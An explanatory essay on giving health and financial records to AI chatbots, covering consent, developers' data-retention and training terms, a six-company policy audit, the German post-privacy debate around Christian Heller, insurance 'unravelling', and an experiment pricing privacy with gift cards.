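# Giving personal data to AI services: consent, health and financial records, and the post-privacy argument

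## What a person hands over, and on what terms

People who give personal data to an AI service let a company's chatbot process it in return for an answer that fits their situation. They type in symptoms, upload lab results, and link clinics or bank accounts so that the chatbot can fetch their records. Doctors, accountants and search engines have long received such information, but a chatbot can take in all of it during one conversation, and the company behind it may use it for more than the answer. Writers who hold the post-privacy position think that personal privacy is disappearing as a norm and that people should adapt to this or welcome it. Others object that the exchange is unequal, since the company writes the terms and can change them.

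Much of this debate treats privacy as control over information. The legal scholar Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined it roughly as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, a patient who tells her doctor everything loses no privacy, because she chose to tell. Under Helen Nissenbaum's rival theory, contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a lab report without a name still counts if someone could work out whose it is. Companies can get permission to use this data through opt-in, where nothing happens until the person agrees, or opt-out, where it happens unless the person objects.

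The European Union's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It requires any organisation that handles personal data to have a legal basis, of which consent is only one, and lets people demand to see, correct or erase what the organisation holds. Health data has stricter protection as "special category data". Bank statements do not, although a payment to a fertility clinic may reveal as much as a diagnosis. The United States has no general federal data-protection law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not most consumer apps. The broadest state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, treats both health information and certain financial account details as sensitive.

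### The path of two records

Suppose a woman with high cholesterol and little money to spare uploads a blood test and last month's bank statement to a chatbot and asks for a diet she can afford.

The service passes both files and her question to a language model on the company's servers, and the model generates a reply. Generating the reply doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that developers set in training and that determine its output, so it stores no information about her in the model. The company, however, now holds the files and the reply, which is also personal data because it links a medical finding to a budget. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) puts uploaded files and data from connected accounts in the same category as typed prompts.

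OpenAI then keeps the conversation in her chat history until she deletes it. Google deletes chats with its Gemini chatbot automatically after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), but users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit instead. She can undo this step by deleting the chat.

The service may also condense what she shared into memory, the notes about a user that a chatbot stores and uses in later conversations, such as "high cholesterol" or "tight budget." OpenAI lists conversations and memories as separate things to delete, so a careful user checks both. Google lets users view, edit and delete a summary of what Gemini has stored about them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of six developers' policies, cites OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can use memories to shape the queries it sends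 to outside search providers. Deleting a memory does not erase queries already sent.

People may read the records as well. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, authorised staff may open user content to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google disconnects a subset of chats from users' accounts and has human reviewers, some of them at outside firms, read them. A lab report usually carries the patient's name and date of birth, so disconnecting the account may not hide much. King and colleagues cite a press investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details; the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Both companies warn users not to enter anything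 they would not want a reviewer to see, but the woman has already done so.

In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters on a large body of text, and afterwards it cannot simply delete one person's contribution. Models sometimes reproduce personal data from their training material, by accident or because an attacker extracts it. The risk from a single blood test is probably small, but King and colleagues note that isolating the effect of any one item is practically impossible, which makes the risk hard to estimate. A user can refuse training only in advance. Anthropic tells users of its chatbot Claude in *How long do you store my data?* that after they switch training off, their data remains in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. How a record reaches the chatbot can matter too. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google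 Drive from training, but may include text that the user copies from them into the chat, such as a bank statement.

OpenAI also gives personal data to contractors for hosting, customer service, payments and similar work, and they may use it only as OpenAI instructs. It may share data with government authorities and other third parties to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. If the company merges, reorganises or goes bankrupt, user data may pass to the successor along with its other assets. Deleting a chat does not delete copies that a court or a buyer already holds.

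Companies may keep some chats after a user deletes them. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs them for legal, security or fraud reasons, or has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account for training. Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a breach of its usage policy. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps, and keeps what its teams review for up to three years.

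The woman can therefore delete her records from history and memory, within those limits, and keep them out of training that has not begun. She cannot undo training that has finished, a person's reading of the records, or their transfer to an outsider.

### What an audit of six companies found

King and colleagues at Stanford University used companies' own documents to examine how much of this a user could learn beforehand. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together held nearly 90 per cent of the US chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices shown to users. Team members coded the 28 documents by hand, using a scheme based mainly on the California law, and a colleague checked each person's coding.

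All six companies appeared to train on their users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin, because its written policies did not mention training and the finding rests on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta gave users no clear way to object to training. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifiers from chats before training, and only Microsoft explicitly excluded the contents of uploaded files. A cholesterol figure typed into its Copilot chatbot might therefore have been used for training, even though the same figure in an uploaded blood test would not have been.

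Developers typically left business customers' data out of training unless the customers opted in, so an office worker had this protection by default at work but had to look for it at home. Finding it took some effort because the companies spread the relevant information over several pages. The team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

This kind of audit can show what companies disclose but not what they do. Where a policy said the company "may" train on a type of data, King and colleagues assumed that it does unless the company had ruled this out. That is arguably the worst case, though the companies chose the vague wording. The team's emphasis on defaults is better supported, because research on choice has repeatedly found that most people leave settings as they are. The label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", may also discourage people from turning the setting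 off, and the team classed it as a form of guilt-shaming.

Anthropic changed its policy on training while the audit was under way. Previously, it trained on a chat only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if the chat had been flagged for safety review. On 28 August 2025 it announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), that it would train on the chats of users who allowed it and keep those users' data for five years instead of 30 days. The change covered the free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms, and after that date they had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using Claude.

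Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in online terms, Wheeler (2025) described it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out, as did King and colleagues. Both descriptions can fit a screen that users cannot skip, since they must make a choice but, under the terms as Wheeler recorded them, training goes ahead unless they disable it. The new terms applied to both new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation about one's cholesterol was enough to bring it under them.

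### The default terms in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all revised their terms since the audit. Two OpenAI help pages, *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) and *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, describe its rules on training.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans | On while the "Keep activity" setting is on | On if the user's model-improvement setting allows it |
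| Reach of switching it off | New conversations only | Future chats, unless the user sends feedback | Old and new chats, except in training already begun or finished |
| Longer retention | De-identified training copies, with no stated limit | Reviewed chats, up to three years | De-identified training copies, up to five years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; deletion within 30 days | No training; deletion after 72 hours in most cases | No training |
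| Advertising | Ads on the Free and Go plans | No use of chats for ads | No ads |

Paying for a personal subscription does not change the training default. ChatGPT Plus and Pro customers start with training switched on, and Claude's Pro and Max plans follow the same rules as its free plan. Both companies exclude business accounts from training by default. Some of the terms in the table cover only current practice. Google, for instance, promises to tell users clearly if it ever starts using Gemini chats for advertising.

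### Data as payment

A chatbot costs money to run, and a company that charges users little or nothing must recover the cost some other way. One common account is that users give their data in exchange for the service. ChatGPT's advertising terms for Europe make this exchange nearly explicit. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), users of the Free and Go plans can consent to ads that draw on their past chats, or take generic ads that depend on the current chat, the location and the time of day. There is also a free option without ads, with additional limits.

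The woman's cholesterol reading is needed to answer her question. It becomes something the company gets in return when the company uses it for its own purposes. OpenAI's legal bases under the GDPR follow nearly the same distinction. It relies on its contract with the user to produce answers, on consent for personalised ads, and on "legitimate interests" for training. This last basis allows an organisation to pursue its own purposes without asking first, provided that the person's rights do not outweigh them. The person may object, so in practice it works as an opt-out.

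Giving data for a service differs from paying money in several ways. A buyer who pays ten euros knows what she has given up, and the seller cannot copy the note. Data remains useful after the exchange, sometimes in ways neither side knew about at the time, and it often describes other people. Trading data for a service therefore needs some protections that a shop purchase has almost automatically. Four conditions make the trade fair. Someone who thinks privacy is a fading norm can accept them too, because they concern the trade and leave open how much privacy is worth.

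The terms must be known and stable. People cannot weigh terms they have not been shown, and if a company changes the terms after collecting their data, they can no longer take that data back.

Agreement is evidence that a deal suits someone only if she could have refused it without serious loss. She must therefore have a real alternative, such as a comparable service on other terms or the same service at an affordable price. If a person with no doctor within reach accepts a chatbot's terms, that shows how much she needs an answer, not whether she is content with the terms.

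People must be able to withdraw permission to use their data, because they learn the consequences of sharing it only afterwards, when they change jobs, fall ill or read about a breach. Irrevocable permission would hold them to a guess they made before they knew those consequences. Withdrawal is useful even if it only stops future use and can't undo past use.

Finally, the deal must not harm anyone outside it, because the two parties can consent only for themselves. The woman's bank statement lists her landlord, the sister who lent her money and perhaps her son's therapist, and an inherited cholesterol disorder in her blood test would reveal something about her parents and children. OpenAI lets users upload their phone's address book, which includes people who have never used its services. Economists call such effects data externalities, and the users who cause them may not know it.

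## Christian Heller's public diary and the argument for giving up privacy

Christian Heller, a blogger in Berlin, published an almost complete record of his daily life for several years. In a part of his website called PlomWiki, he noted what he ate, what he was working on and how he spent his time. He also put his bank details online. Haiko Prengel, who wrote about him for the German news agency DPA in 2013, found many of the notes banal, but according to The Local's *Berlin blogger records entire life online*, Heller also recorded sexual encounters and experiments with drugs. One Sunday in October 2013, he wasted time on Reddit, had sex, followed Marxist debates on Twitter and cleaned.

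Heller called this a post-privacy experiment. He had argued for the idea since December 2008, when he spoke at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. The club's *Speakers at 25C3* (2008) describes him as an East Berliner with a degree in philosophy and film studies who had been a television presenter as a child. His book *Post-Privacy: Prima leben ohne Privatsphäre* ("Living well without privacy") followed in 2011. According to the blurb on Schweitzer Online's page for the book, data protection can at best postpone the unavoidable, so the more important question is how to live well without privacy. Heller tried to answer that question with the diary. He also thought that information became more useful when it was public, and he told Prengel that keeping the record gave him great pleasure.

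Few people seem to have read Heller's diary. He said so himself and did not check his visitor statistics. Neither Prengel nor The Local reported that anyone had used the diary against him, but this is weak evidence that such exposure is safe. A nurse who logged her drug use under her own name might have fared worse. Heller wrote and lectured about internet culture, so his openness probably helped his career. The Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a research institute near Frankfurt, hosted him as a fellow in October 2012, partly so that he could present the post-privacy movement at a conference.

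Heller's diary does well on two of the four conditions of a fair bargain. He set the terms himself, and he had a real alternative, since nobody made the diary a condition of anything he needed. He could stop writing, but he could not withdraw what he had already published. He had made the same point about all stored data in a slide from *Embracing Post-Privacy* (Heller, 2008): "once information is in, it cannot be removed again". Companies that build language models have since collected large parts of the public web for training, a use that few diarists in 2010 could have expected.

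The diary also included other people, since sex usually involves a partner and bank records tend to name whoever paid or received the money. Constanze Kurz and Frank Rieger, spokespeople for the Chaos Computer Club, warned in 2011 that mixing with people who have no privacy manners could be as risky as sleeping with people who refuse safe sex. Ganz (2015), in *Zehn Jahre Netzbewegung*, a study of German internet activism, objected that nobody can avoid such people. Any acquaintance can pass on your phone number by giving WhatsApp access to an address book.

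### From Scott McNealy to the Spackeria

Technology executives had announced the end of privacy before Heller did, and in blunter terms. In January 1999 Scott McNealy, the head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told reporters at the launch of Jini, a system that let devices find one another over a network, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." The wording varies in later retellings, including Deutsche Telekom's *Come right in*. McNealy was selling technology that connected devices, so he had a commercial reason to want the debate about privacy to end.

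At an awards ceremony in January 2010, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg said that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and "that social norm is just something that has evolved over time". The introduction to the German book *Schöne neue Kommunikationswelt* quotes his statement about the norm. Many writers instead attribute to him the line "Privacy is no longer a social norm", which is close to a newspaper headline that presented the change he described as the end of the norm.

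A month earlier, Facebook had asked its users to review their settings and had recommended that many of them make their posts visible to everyone. It reported that 35 per cent of the people who had never changed their settings before now did so. In a talk in March 2010, danah boyd, who studies how young people use social media, pointed out that the other 65 per cent had therefore accepted the public default. She had also been asking users without technical knowledge what they thought their settings were, then looking at the settings with them, and had yet to find anyone who was right. If people were sharing publicly without realising it, Zuckerberg's evidence for a new norm came partly from his own company's design decision. In boyd's view, people still cared about privacy, by which they meant control over a situation, including who was listening.

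In Germany, a group called the Spackeria, founded in 2011, took up the post-privacy position. Its name played on *Spacko*, a rude word for an idiot, which a critic had used for people who shared Heller's opinion. Its members included the computer scientist Jürgen Geuter, whom the civil liberties association Humanistische Union invited to a debate as the group's representative, and Julia Schramm, who told *Der Spiegel*'s website that privacy was "so Eighties". In *Kontrollverlust und Kunst*, Seemann traced the German debate to three sources: Heller's theses, his own argument that people had lost control of their data, and a conference talk by the American journalist Jeff Jarvis, who wondered why Germans who sat naked in mixed saunas were so guarded about their data. Disputes over Google Street View and WikiLeaks then brought the subject to a wider public.

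The Spackeria had twelve members at its height, according to Ganz, and by 2015 two people were running its blog. Its ideas spread far for such a small group. Ganz interviewed twelve internet activists between 2011 and 2013, and eleven of them brought up post-privacy when explaining their own views, often to set themselves apart from it.

The post-privacy position combines three claims: that privacy is vanishing and cannot be saved, that openness would be better anyway, and that ordinary people have nothing to fear. A person can accept one without the others.

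### Can privacy still be saved?

In his talk, Heller described an uneven battle between a "privacy-eating monster" and an army of defenders. The monster was well fed, attractive and increasingly intelligent. The army had ineffective laws and insecure technology, and its soldiers belonged to a generation that was dying out. His best argument is that the defenders can never finally win, because they must keep protecting every secret and any secret that gets out stays out.

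Later research strengthened this argument by showing that computers can infer what people never disclosed. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) trained a statistical model on the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was gay 88 per cent of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by American intelligence also supported the argument, and they did not change Heller's views.

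Other predictions turned out less well. In his slides, Heller dismissed law as ineffective and technology as insecure, but the European Union has since adopted the GDPR, and in 2016 WhatsApp began to encrypt the messages of more than a billion people so that the company could not read them. Ganz observed in 2015 that the great majority of users did not want to put their communication on the web for everyone. They used platforms to control which other people saw what, knowing that the platform and the intelligence services could see everything. Seemann named this arrangement "platform privacy", and Ganz thought it refuted both the post-privacy camp and the traditional defenders of data protection. Chatbots work in much the same way, since a user can ask about a rash without telling her colleagues, but the company can see her question.

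Some people also benefit from the belief that the loss of privacy is inevitable. In the opening essay of *Transparenz und Privatsphäre* (2013), a magazine issue by Rieger, Kilian and colleagues, Frank Rieger complained that those who earned most from the loss presented it as a law of nature and disliked discussing the profit. Their motive does not make the prediction false, but much of the loss depends on decisions that companies could make differently. In the Stanford audit of six chatbot developers, only Microsoft described removing names and phone numbers before training, though the other five had no technical obstacle to doing the same.

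The book's blurb supports the prediction by saying that there were times without privacy before and that there will be again. Andreas Weigend, a former chief scientist of Amazon, made a similar argument in *Data for the People* (2017). Paul Bernal, reviewing that book for Times Higher Education, called the idea that people once lived in public "a seductive myth" and wrote that it ignored historical and cultural evidence. Even if villagers did know one another's business, they could not search thirty years of it in a second, and the people watching them were their neighbors.

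Even if privacy is in decline, it does not follow that people should stop defending it. Peter Schaar, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, reviewed Heller's book and called its thesis naive and dangerous. According to Prengel, Schaar rejected the idea of making the best of surveillance just because technology now allows it, and wanted laws and technical designs that would protect people's control over their data. Even according to the book's blurb, data protection can delay the loss of privacy, and that delay can be valuable. For example, a woman who keeps a psychiatric diagnosis from her employers until she retires has got nearly everything she wanted from privacy, even if the diagnosis becomes public later.

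In *Life After Privacy*, the philosopher Firmin DeBrabander (2021) accepts much of the pessimism about privacy but doesn't share Heller's cheerfulness. He thinks people give up their privacy willingly, and that privacy has been rare in history and is a poor foundation for democracy. He would rather put the effort into public life, where citizens can organise against governments and companies. This is a serious alternative, but organisers have often needed some privacy, for instance to meet before their employer knew about the union.

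### Would openness be better?

The best-known case for openness comes from the American science fiction writer David Brin, whose book *The Transparent Society* (1998) was on Heller's reading list. Brin described two future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin took the cameras as given and argued that freedom depended on who could see the pictures. He did not want to abolish privacy, and he expected people in the second city to keep a good deal of it because they could catch anyone who spied on them. Heller's slides follow Brin here, with the rule that more powerful people should be more transparent.

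Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, attacked this reasoning in a 2008 article for *Wired*, arguing that the same information is more useful to a person who already has power. When a police officer asks to see your identity card, he can look you up in a database and detain you. If he shows you his card in return, you learn only his name. Likewise, a patient whose doctor tells her to undress gains nothing by asking him to undress first. Openness on both sides therefore doesn't remove the imbalance of power and may make it worse.

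Brin replied in the same magazine a few days later. He agreed that power was unequal and thought this was why citizens had to watch the powerful in return. He argued that the powerful would always find ways to watch others and that no law had ever stopped them for long, but that scrutiny by citizens had sometimes restrained them. Some good evidence supports him, such as a teenager's phone video of the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, which contradicted the police department's first account and helped to convict an officer of murder.

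Much depends, then, on whether people can look back at those who watch them, and with companies they mostly can't. Rieger wrote that the large internet firms used trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and that when they showed users their own data, they left out the sensitive parts, which were how they had combined the data and what they had inferred from it. Governments can be just as one-sided. In the Chinese city of Jinan, according to Deutsche Telekom, cameras with facial recognition caught people crossing against a red light, and the system sent a photo to their employers. Fewer people died at the junctions afterwards, which is a real benefit if the cameras caused it, but the pedestrians got no comparable information about their employers. A person who uploads a bank statement to a chatbot is in a similar position, because the company can read her financial records but she can learn little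 about the company beyond what is in its privacy policy. Brin's argument does not support this kind of disclosure and arguably counts against it.

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, defended openness for a different reason. In articles from 1978 onwards, he argued that people who demand privacy often want to hide damaging facts about themselves from those they deal with. He compared a job applicant who hides a criminal record to a seller who hides a fault in a car, and saw no more reason for the law to help one than the other. He accepted that others might react unfairly to the truth, but expected competition to correct this. If most employers wrongly reject good workers because they have convictions, an employer who knows better can hire them cheaply and do better than his rivals.

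Feminist writers objected that privacy had protected men. In *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that the law, by treating the home as private, had left women alone with men who beat and raped them. Schramm (2015) took up this argument in *Denn sie wissen, was sie tun*, after her time in the Spackeria. She wrote that privacy began as a right that white male property owners held against the state, and that it meant isolation and silence for everyone with less power. Heller's slides drew the same contrast in two columns, listing woman, isolation and the closeted homosexual under private, and man, connection and the gay pride parade under public.

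The history is largely right, but it concerns the privacy of households. An abused wife needs privacy of her own, such as a bank account her husband cannot see, a doctor who will not ring home, and an address he cannot find. The philosopher Anita Allen argued in *Uneasy Access* (1988) that women had had too much of the wrong kinds of privacy and too little of the right ones. Although exposing everyone's data would help the police find abusers, it would also make it easier for abusers to find their wives.

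Communitarians, who think that liberal societies neglect the common good, also argued that privacy can harm public health and safety. In *The Limits of Privacy* (1999), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that privacy should sometimes give way, for example so that hospitals could test newborns for HIV and treat them. But he thought the main danger to the privacy of medical records came from companies seeking profit, and that patients needed more protection from them. Someone who accepts Etzioni's whole argument would be wary of sharing blood test results with a company whose use of them serves no public purpose.

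Heller hoped that giving up privacy would make people more tolerant. He argued that once everyone's oddities are visible, nobody can pretend to be normal, and people will stop punishing one another for being different. Ganz reports that Heller's models were the sexual revolution and the coming-out of gay people. In Heller's view, the state and society grant privacy on condition that people behave as expected in public, so anything unusual stays hidden and people who could have supported one another never meet. In the future he imagined, employers who search for applicants online would be no threat, because every applicant would have something embarrassing on record and an empty record would look suspicious.

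There is evidence for a version of this. As more gay Americans came out, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to around 70 per cent in the early 2020s. Knowing gay people personally was probably one of many causes. But people who came out usually chose when to do it and whom to tell first, while people exposed by a data leak or an inference from their "likes" have no such choice.

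Posner's argument from competition and Heller's argument from tolerance both imply that exposure should harm members of minorities less and less. András Tilcsik (2011) tested this by answering 1,769 job advertisements in seven American states with pairs of similar invented CVs, one of which mentioned a post in a gay student organisation. Employers invited 11.5 per cent of the apparently heterosexual men to an interview and 7.2 per cent of the apparently gay ones. The gap was large in Texas, Ohio and Florida and small in the other states.

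Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong (2020) ran a similar test with social media profiles. They applied to more than 4,000 American employers and revealed the candidates' sexuality or religion only online. Openly gay candidates did as well as heterosexual ones, which Heller could fairly call progress. Muslim candidates received 13 per cent fewer interview invitations than Christian ones, a difference that was not statistically significant nationally but was in areas with many Republican voters. Many employers never looked the candidates up, so the penalty from those who did was probably larger than the average. The harm from exposure thus varies with the trait and the place, and people cannot easily predict it. Heller ran his experiment under favourable conditions, since he is white and educated and lived in a liberal city.

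### "I have nothing to hide"

People outside the debate repeat the third claim most often. When he ran Google, Eric Schmidt said that people doing something they wanted to keep from everybody should perhaps not be doing it. Rieger noticed officials arguing in a similar way that since everyone undresses on the internet anyway, nobody should fuss if the state wants some data too. Officials who argue this way use some people's voluntary openness to justify taking data from the rest.

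Daniel Solove, an American law professor, answered this view in a 2007 article and in his book *Nothing to Hide* (2011). He thinks it wrongly assumes that privacy is about concealing bad things. Much of the harm comes from what institutions do with harmless facts. For example, a shop knows that a woman bought a book about cancer and a wig. Each purchase proves little, but together they suggest that she is having chemotherapy. Solove calls this aggregation. He also describes exclusion, where people cannot find out what an organisation holds about them or correct it, and secondary use, where the organisation uses the data for a purpose nobody agreed to. He thinks George Orwell's Big Brother is the wrong image for these problems and prefers Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials decide a man's fate from a file he never gets to read.

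This reply works well for the kind of records people give to chatbots. A bank statement is largely a list of purchases like the book and the wig, and neither the owner nor the company needs to consider any of them secret. The reply works less well against someone who has considered aggregation and still thinks the risk is small. The risk is small for most people on most days, but, as with house fires, the harm falls on a minority whom nobody can identify beforehand.

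Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to say exactly when a harmless fact has gone to the wrong place. It describes every flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender shares the information). When a medical record moves from a doctor to an insurer, for example, the patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender, and the insurer is the recipient. A flow respects privacy if all five parameters match the norms of the setting.

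| Parameter | Patient tells the doctor | Insurer pays the bill | Insurer prices a life policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Patient | Doctor | Insurer's claims department |
| Recipient | Doctor | Insurer's claims department | Insurer's life insurance department |
| Type of information | Symptoms and history | Diagnosis and treatment | Diagnosis and treatment |
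| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | As far as needed to settle the bill | Without asking, to set a price |

Most patients expect their doctor to send a diagnosis to their insurer, and this violates no norm. If the insurer then moves the diagnosis to another department, it breaks a norm, even though no outsider has learned anything. Classifying facts only as secret or public would miss this. Zuckerberg's remark could lead to the same mistake, since people who share more with their friends have not agreed to share that information with advertisers.

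The theory has a weakness when a technology is new, because no norms exist yet. A chatbot may act as doctor, accountant and friend within ten minutes, and people have different expectations of each. In such cases, Nissenbaum asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. By that standard, a chatbot that explains a blood test to someone who cannot afford a doctor could improve health care, but using the results to choose advertisements would be hard to defend.

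### How silence becomes expensive

The argument so far assumes that people who dislike disclosure can decline it. The law professor Scott Peppet questioned this in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), building on a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had published separately thirty years earlier. If people can easily prove good facts about themselves, those with the best facts will do so, and everyone else will look worse for keeping quiet. Peppet called the consequence unravelling.

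In a simple example, five people apply for health insurance. Their expected medical costs for the year are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Each knows their own figure and can prove it with medical records, but the insurer can't tell them apart unless they share those records. The insurer aims only to cover its costs, so it charges everyone who doesn't share their records the average expected cost of that group. At first nobody shares, so all five pay 3,000.

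Ada will cost the insurer 1,000 but is charged 3,000, so she shows her records and pays 1,000. The average cost of the remaining four is now 3,500, which gives Ben, who will cost 2,000, even more reason to disclose than before. Once he does, the price for those who haven't disclosed rises to 4,000. Carla will cost 3,000, the same as her original price, so she had no reason to disclose at the start, but now she does. After her the average is 4,500, and David discloses to save 500. Only Eva is left, and the insurer charges her 5,000 without having seen her records.

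| Applicant | Expected cost | Price of silence when their turn comes | Saved by disclosing | Final price against the original 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 less |
| Ben | 2,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 less |
| Carla | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | The same |
| David | 4,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 1,000 more |
| Eva | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 2,000 more |

The insurer takes in 15,000 both before and after, so it has not profited, and it never demanded a record. This considerably strengthens the claim that the loss of privacy is inevitable, because privacy disappears here through four sensible decisions, without a surveillance state or a greedy company. Heller's remark that emptiness is suspicious describes Eva's position exactly.

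The same example weakens the claim that people who disclose have freely chosen a good bargain. David consents and is better off than if he had refused, but he is 1,000 worse off than when nobody disclosed. His consent alone would suggest that he valued the insurance discount more than his privacy, even though other people's disclosures had taken away the option he preferred. Two of the four conditions fail, because he has no real alternative and Ada's deal imposed a cost on people who were not part of it. This is a special case of a data externality.

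Posner would presumably approve, since Eva no longer gets insurance at a price that doesn't reflect her condition. But insurance is supposed to spread risk, and once everyone's costs are known there is no risk left to spread. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make people worse off in this way if it comes out before they buy insurance. A healthy twenty-year-old who doesn't know whether she will end up like Ada or Eva would probably prefer the same price for everyone.

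Unravelling often stops partway. Suppose that proving one's costs takes 600 in effort, fees and embarrassment. Ada, Ben and Carla still gain by doing it, but David would spend 600 to save 500, so he keeps quiet, and he and Eva each pay 4,500. Unravelling also requires applicants who know their own health and an insurer that notices silence and interprets it correctly.

Lawmakers can stop unravelling altogether by forbidding the use of the information. Since 2008 the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act has barred American health insurers and employers from using genetic tests in their decisions, though it does not cover life insurance. In Germany the public health insurers set contributions according to income, so members get no discount for proving they are healthy, and keeping quiet reveals nothing about their health. Unravelling is therefore likely to reduce privacy only where the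 law lets companies reward disclosure.

### Telling an AI assistant everything

Heller promised in 2008 that "the more you give, the more you receive", referring to a global network of minds. His promise was vague at the time, but it is close to literally true of chatbots. In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, imagined the trade-off as a single slider running from private and generic treatment to personal and transparent treatment, and he expected most people to push it towards the personal end.

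Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the far end of that slider to young company founders in May 2025. His ideal was a small reasoning model with room for a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which would hold every conversation, book and email of its user's life. Altman does not call himself a defender of post-privacy, but his ideal would require people to disclose more than Heller ever did. It also allows a better argument for disclosure than the Spackeria had.

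One argument for sharing personal data is that AI services give worse help without it. A chatbot with no record of a patient's kidney disease may recommend a painkiller that harms her, and it cannot plan her budget without knowing her rent. Few doctors have time to read a patient's full history, which is often scattered over several clinics, while a model can read all of it for every question. People may also find it easier to ask a machine about an infection or a debt, because they need not fear gossip. They can get the benefit Heller hoped for from tolerance without waiting for their neighbours to become tolerant. And since the clinic and the bank already hold the records, one more copy adds little exposure.

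The last step is the weakest. A clinic has the blood test and a bank has the spending records, and combining them reveals what neither could see alone, as with the book and the wig. The point about shame is true, but it counts in favour of privacy. People confide in a machine because they believe that what they tell it will go no further, just as patients confide in doctors, who have a duty of confidentiality. Altman seems to agree, since in June 2025 he proposed that conversations with an AI should have protection like that of conversations with a lawyer or a doctor. If confidentiality makes full disclosure reasonable, then the best modern argument for telling an assistant everything depends on the norm that Heller thought obsolete.

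A confidential assistant would still make unravelling easier. In the insurance example, David kept his records to himself as long as proving his costs took 600 worth of trouble. An assistant with access to his connected accounts could assemble the proof in a minute and send it to the insurer at his request. The 500 would then be worth claiming, and only Eva would still be keeping her records private.

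## What people reveal, and what they say privacy is worth

The post-privacy position is partly a factual claim that people no longer expect privacy, or soon won't. Zuckerberg's evidence was that people were sharing more. But a norm is an expectation about how people ought to behave, and it can survive a good deal of behaviour that seems to contradict it. Drivers who speed, for example, still get angry when someone races past their children's school. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing what people disclose, whether they understood what they were disclosing, and whether they would object to what a company then did with it.

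### The gift cards

For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein measured the price of privacy at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, their assistants offered women entering two clothes shops a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending. The survey was a pretext, and the experiment began when the women came out to collect their cards. The researchers promised not to link a woman's name to what she bought with a $10 card, but they would link it to her purchases with a $12 card. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked", which might have given away the purpose.

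The study had 349 participants. Women in the four main groups could all leave with either card, but the researchers varied which card, if any, they started with. One group received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, and another received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. The other two groups started with no card and chose one after reading a sheet that described both, in a different order for each group.

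| Starting point | Women | Left with the private $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the private $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
| No card, private card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| No card, named card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Holding the named $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

A fifth group chose between a named $10 card and a private $12 card, and 95.7 per cent took the private one, so the women had evidently understood the offer. The order in which the cards were described made only a marginally significant difference (p = 0.056), but the gap between the women who started with the private card and those who started with the named one was very unlikely to be due to chance.

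Economists distinguish between the least a person would accept to give something up, her willingness to accept, and the most she would pay to get it, her willingness to pay. A woman who swapped the private card for the named one sold her privacy for $2, and a woman who swapped the other way bought it for $2. Women who started with the private card were five times as likely to end up with it as women who started with the named one. Standard theory predicts about the same share in each group, because the researchers assigned the women at random and both groups chose between the same two outcomes, $10 with privacy and $12 without.

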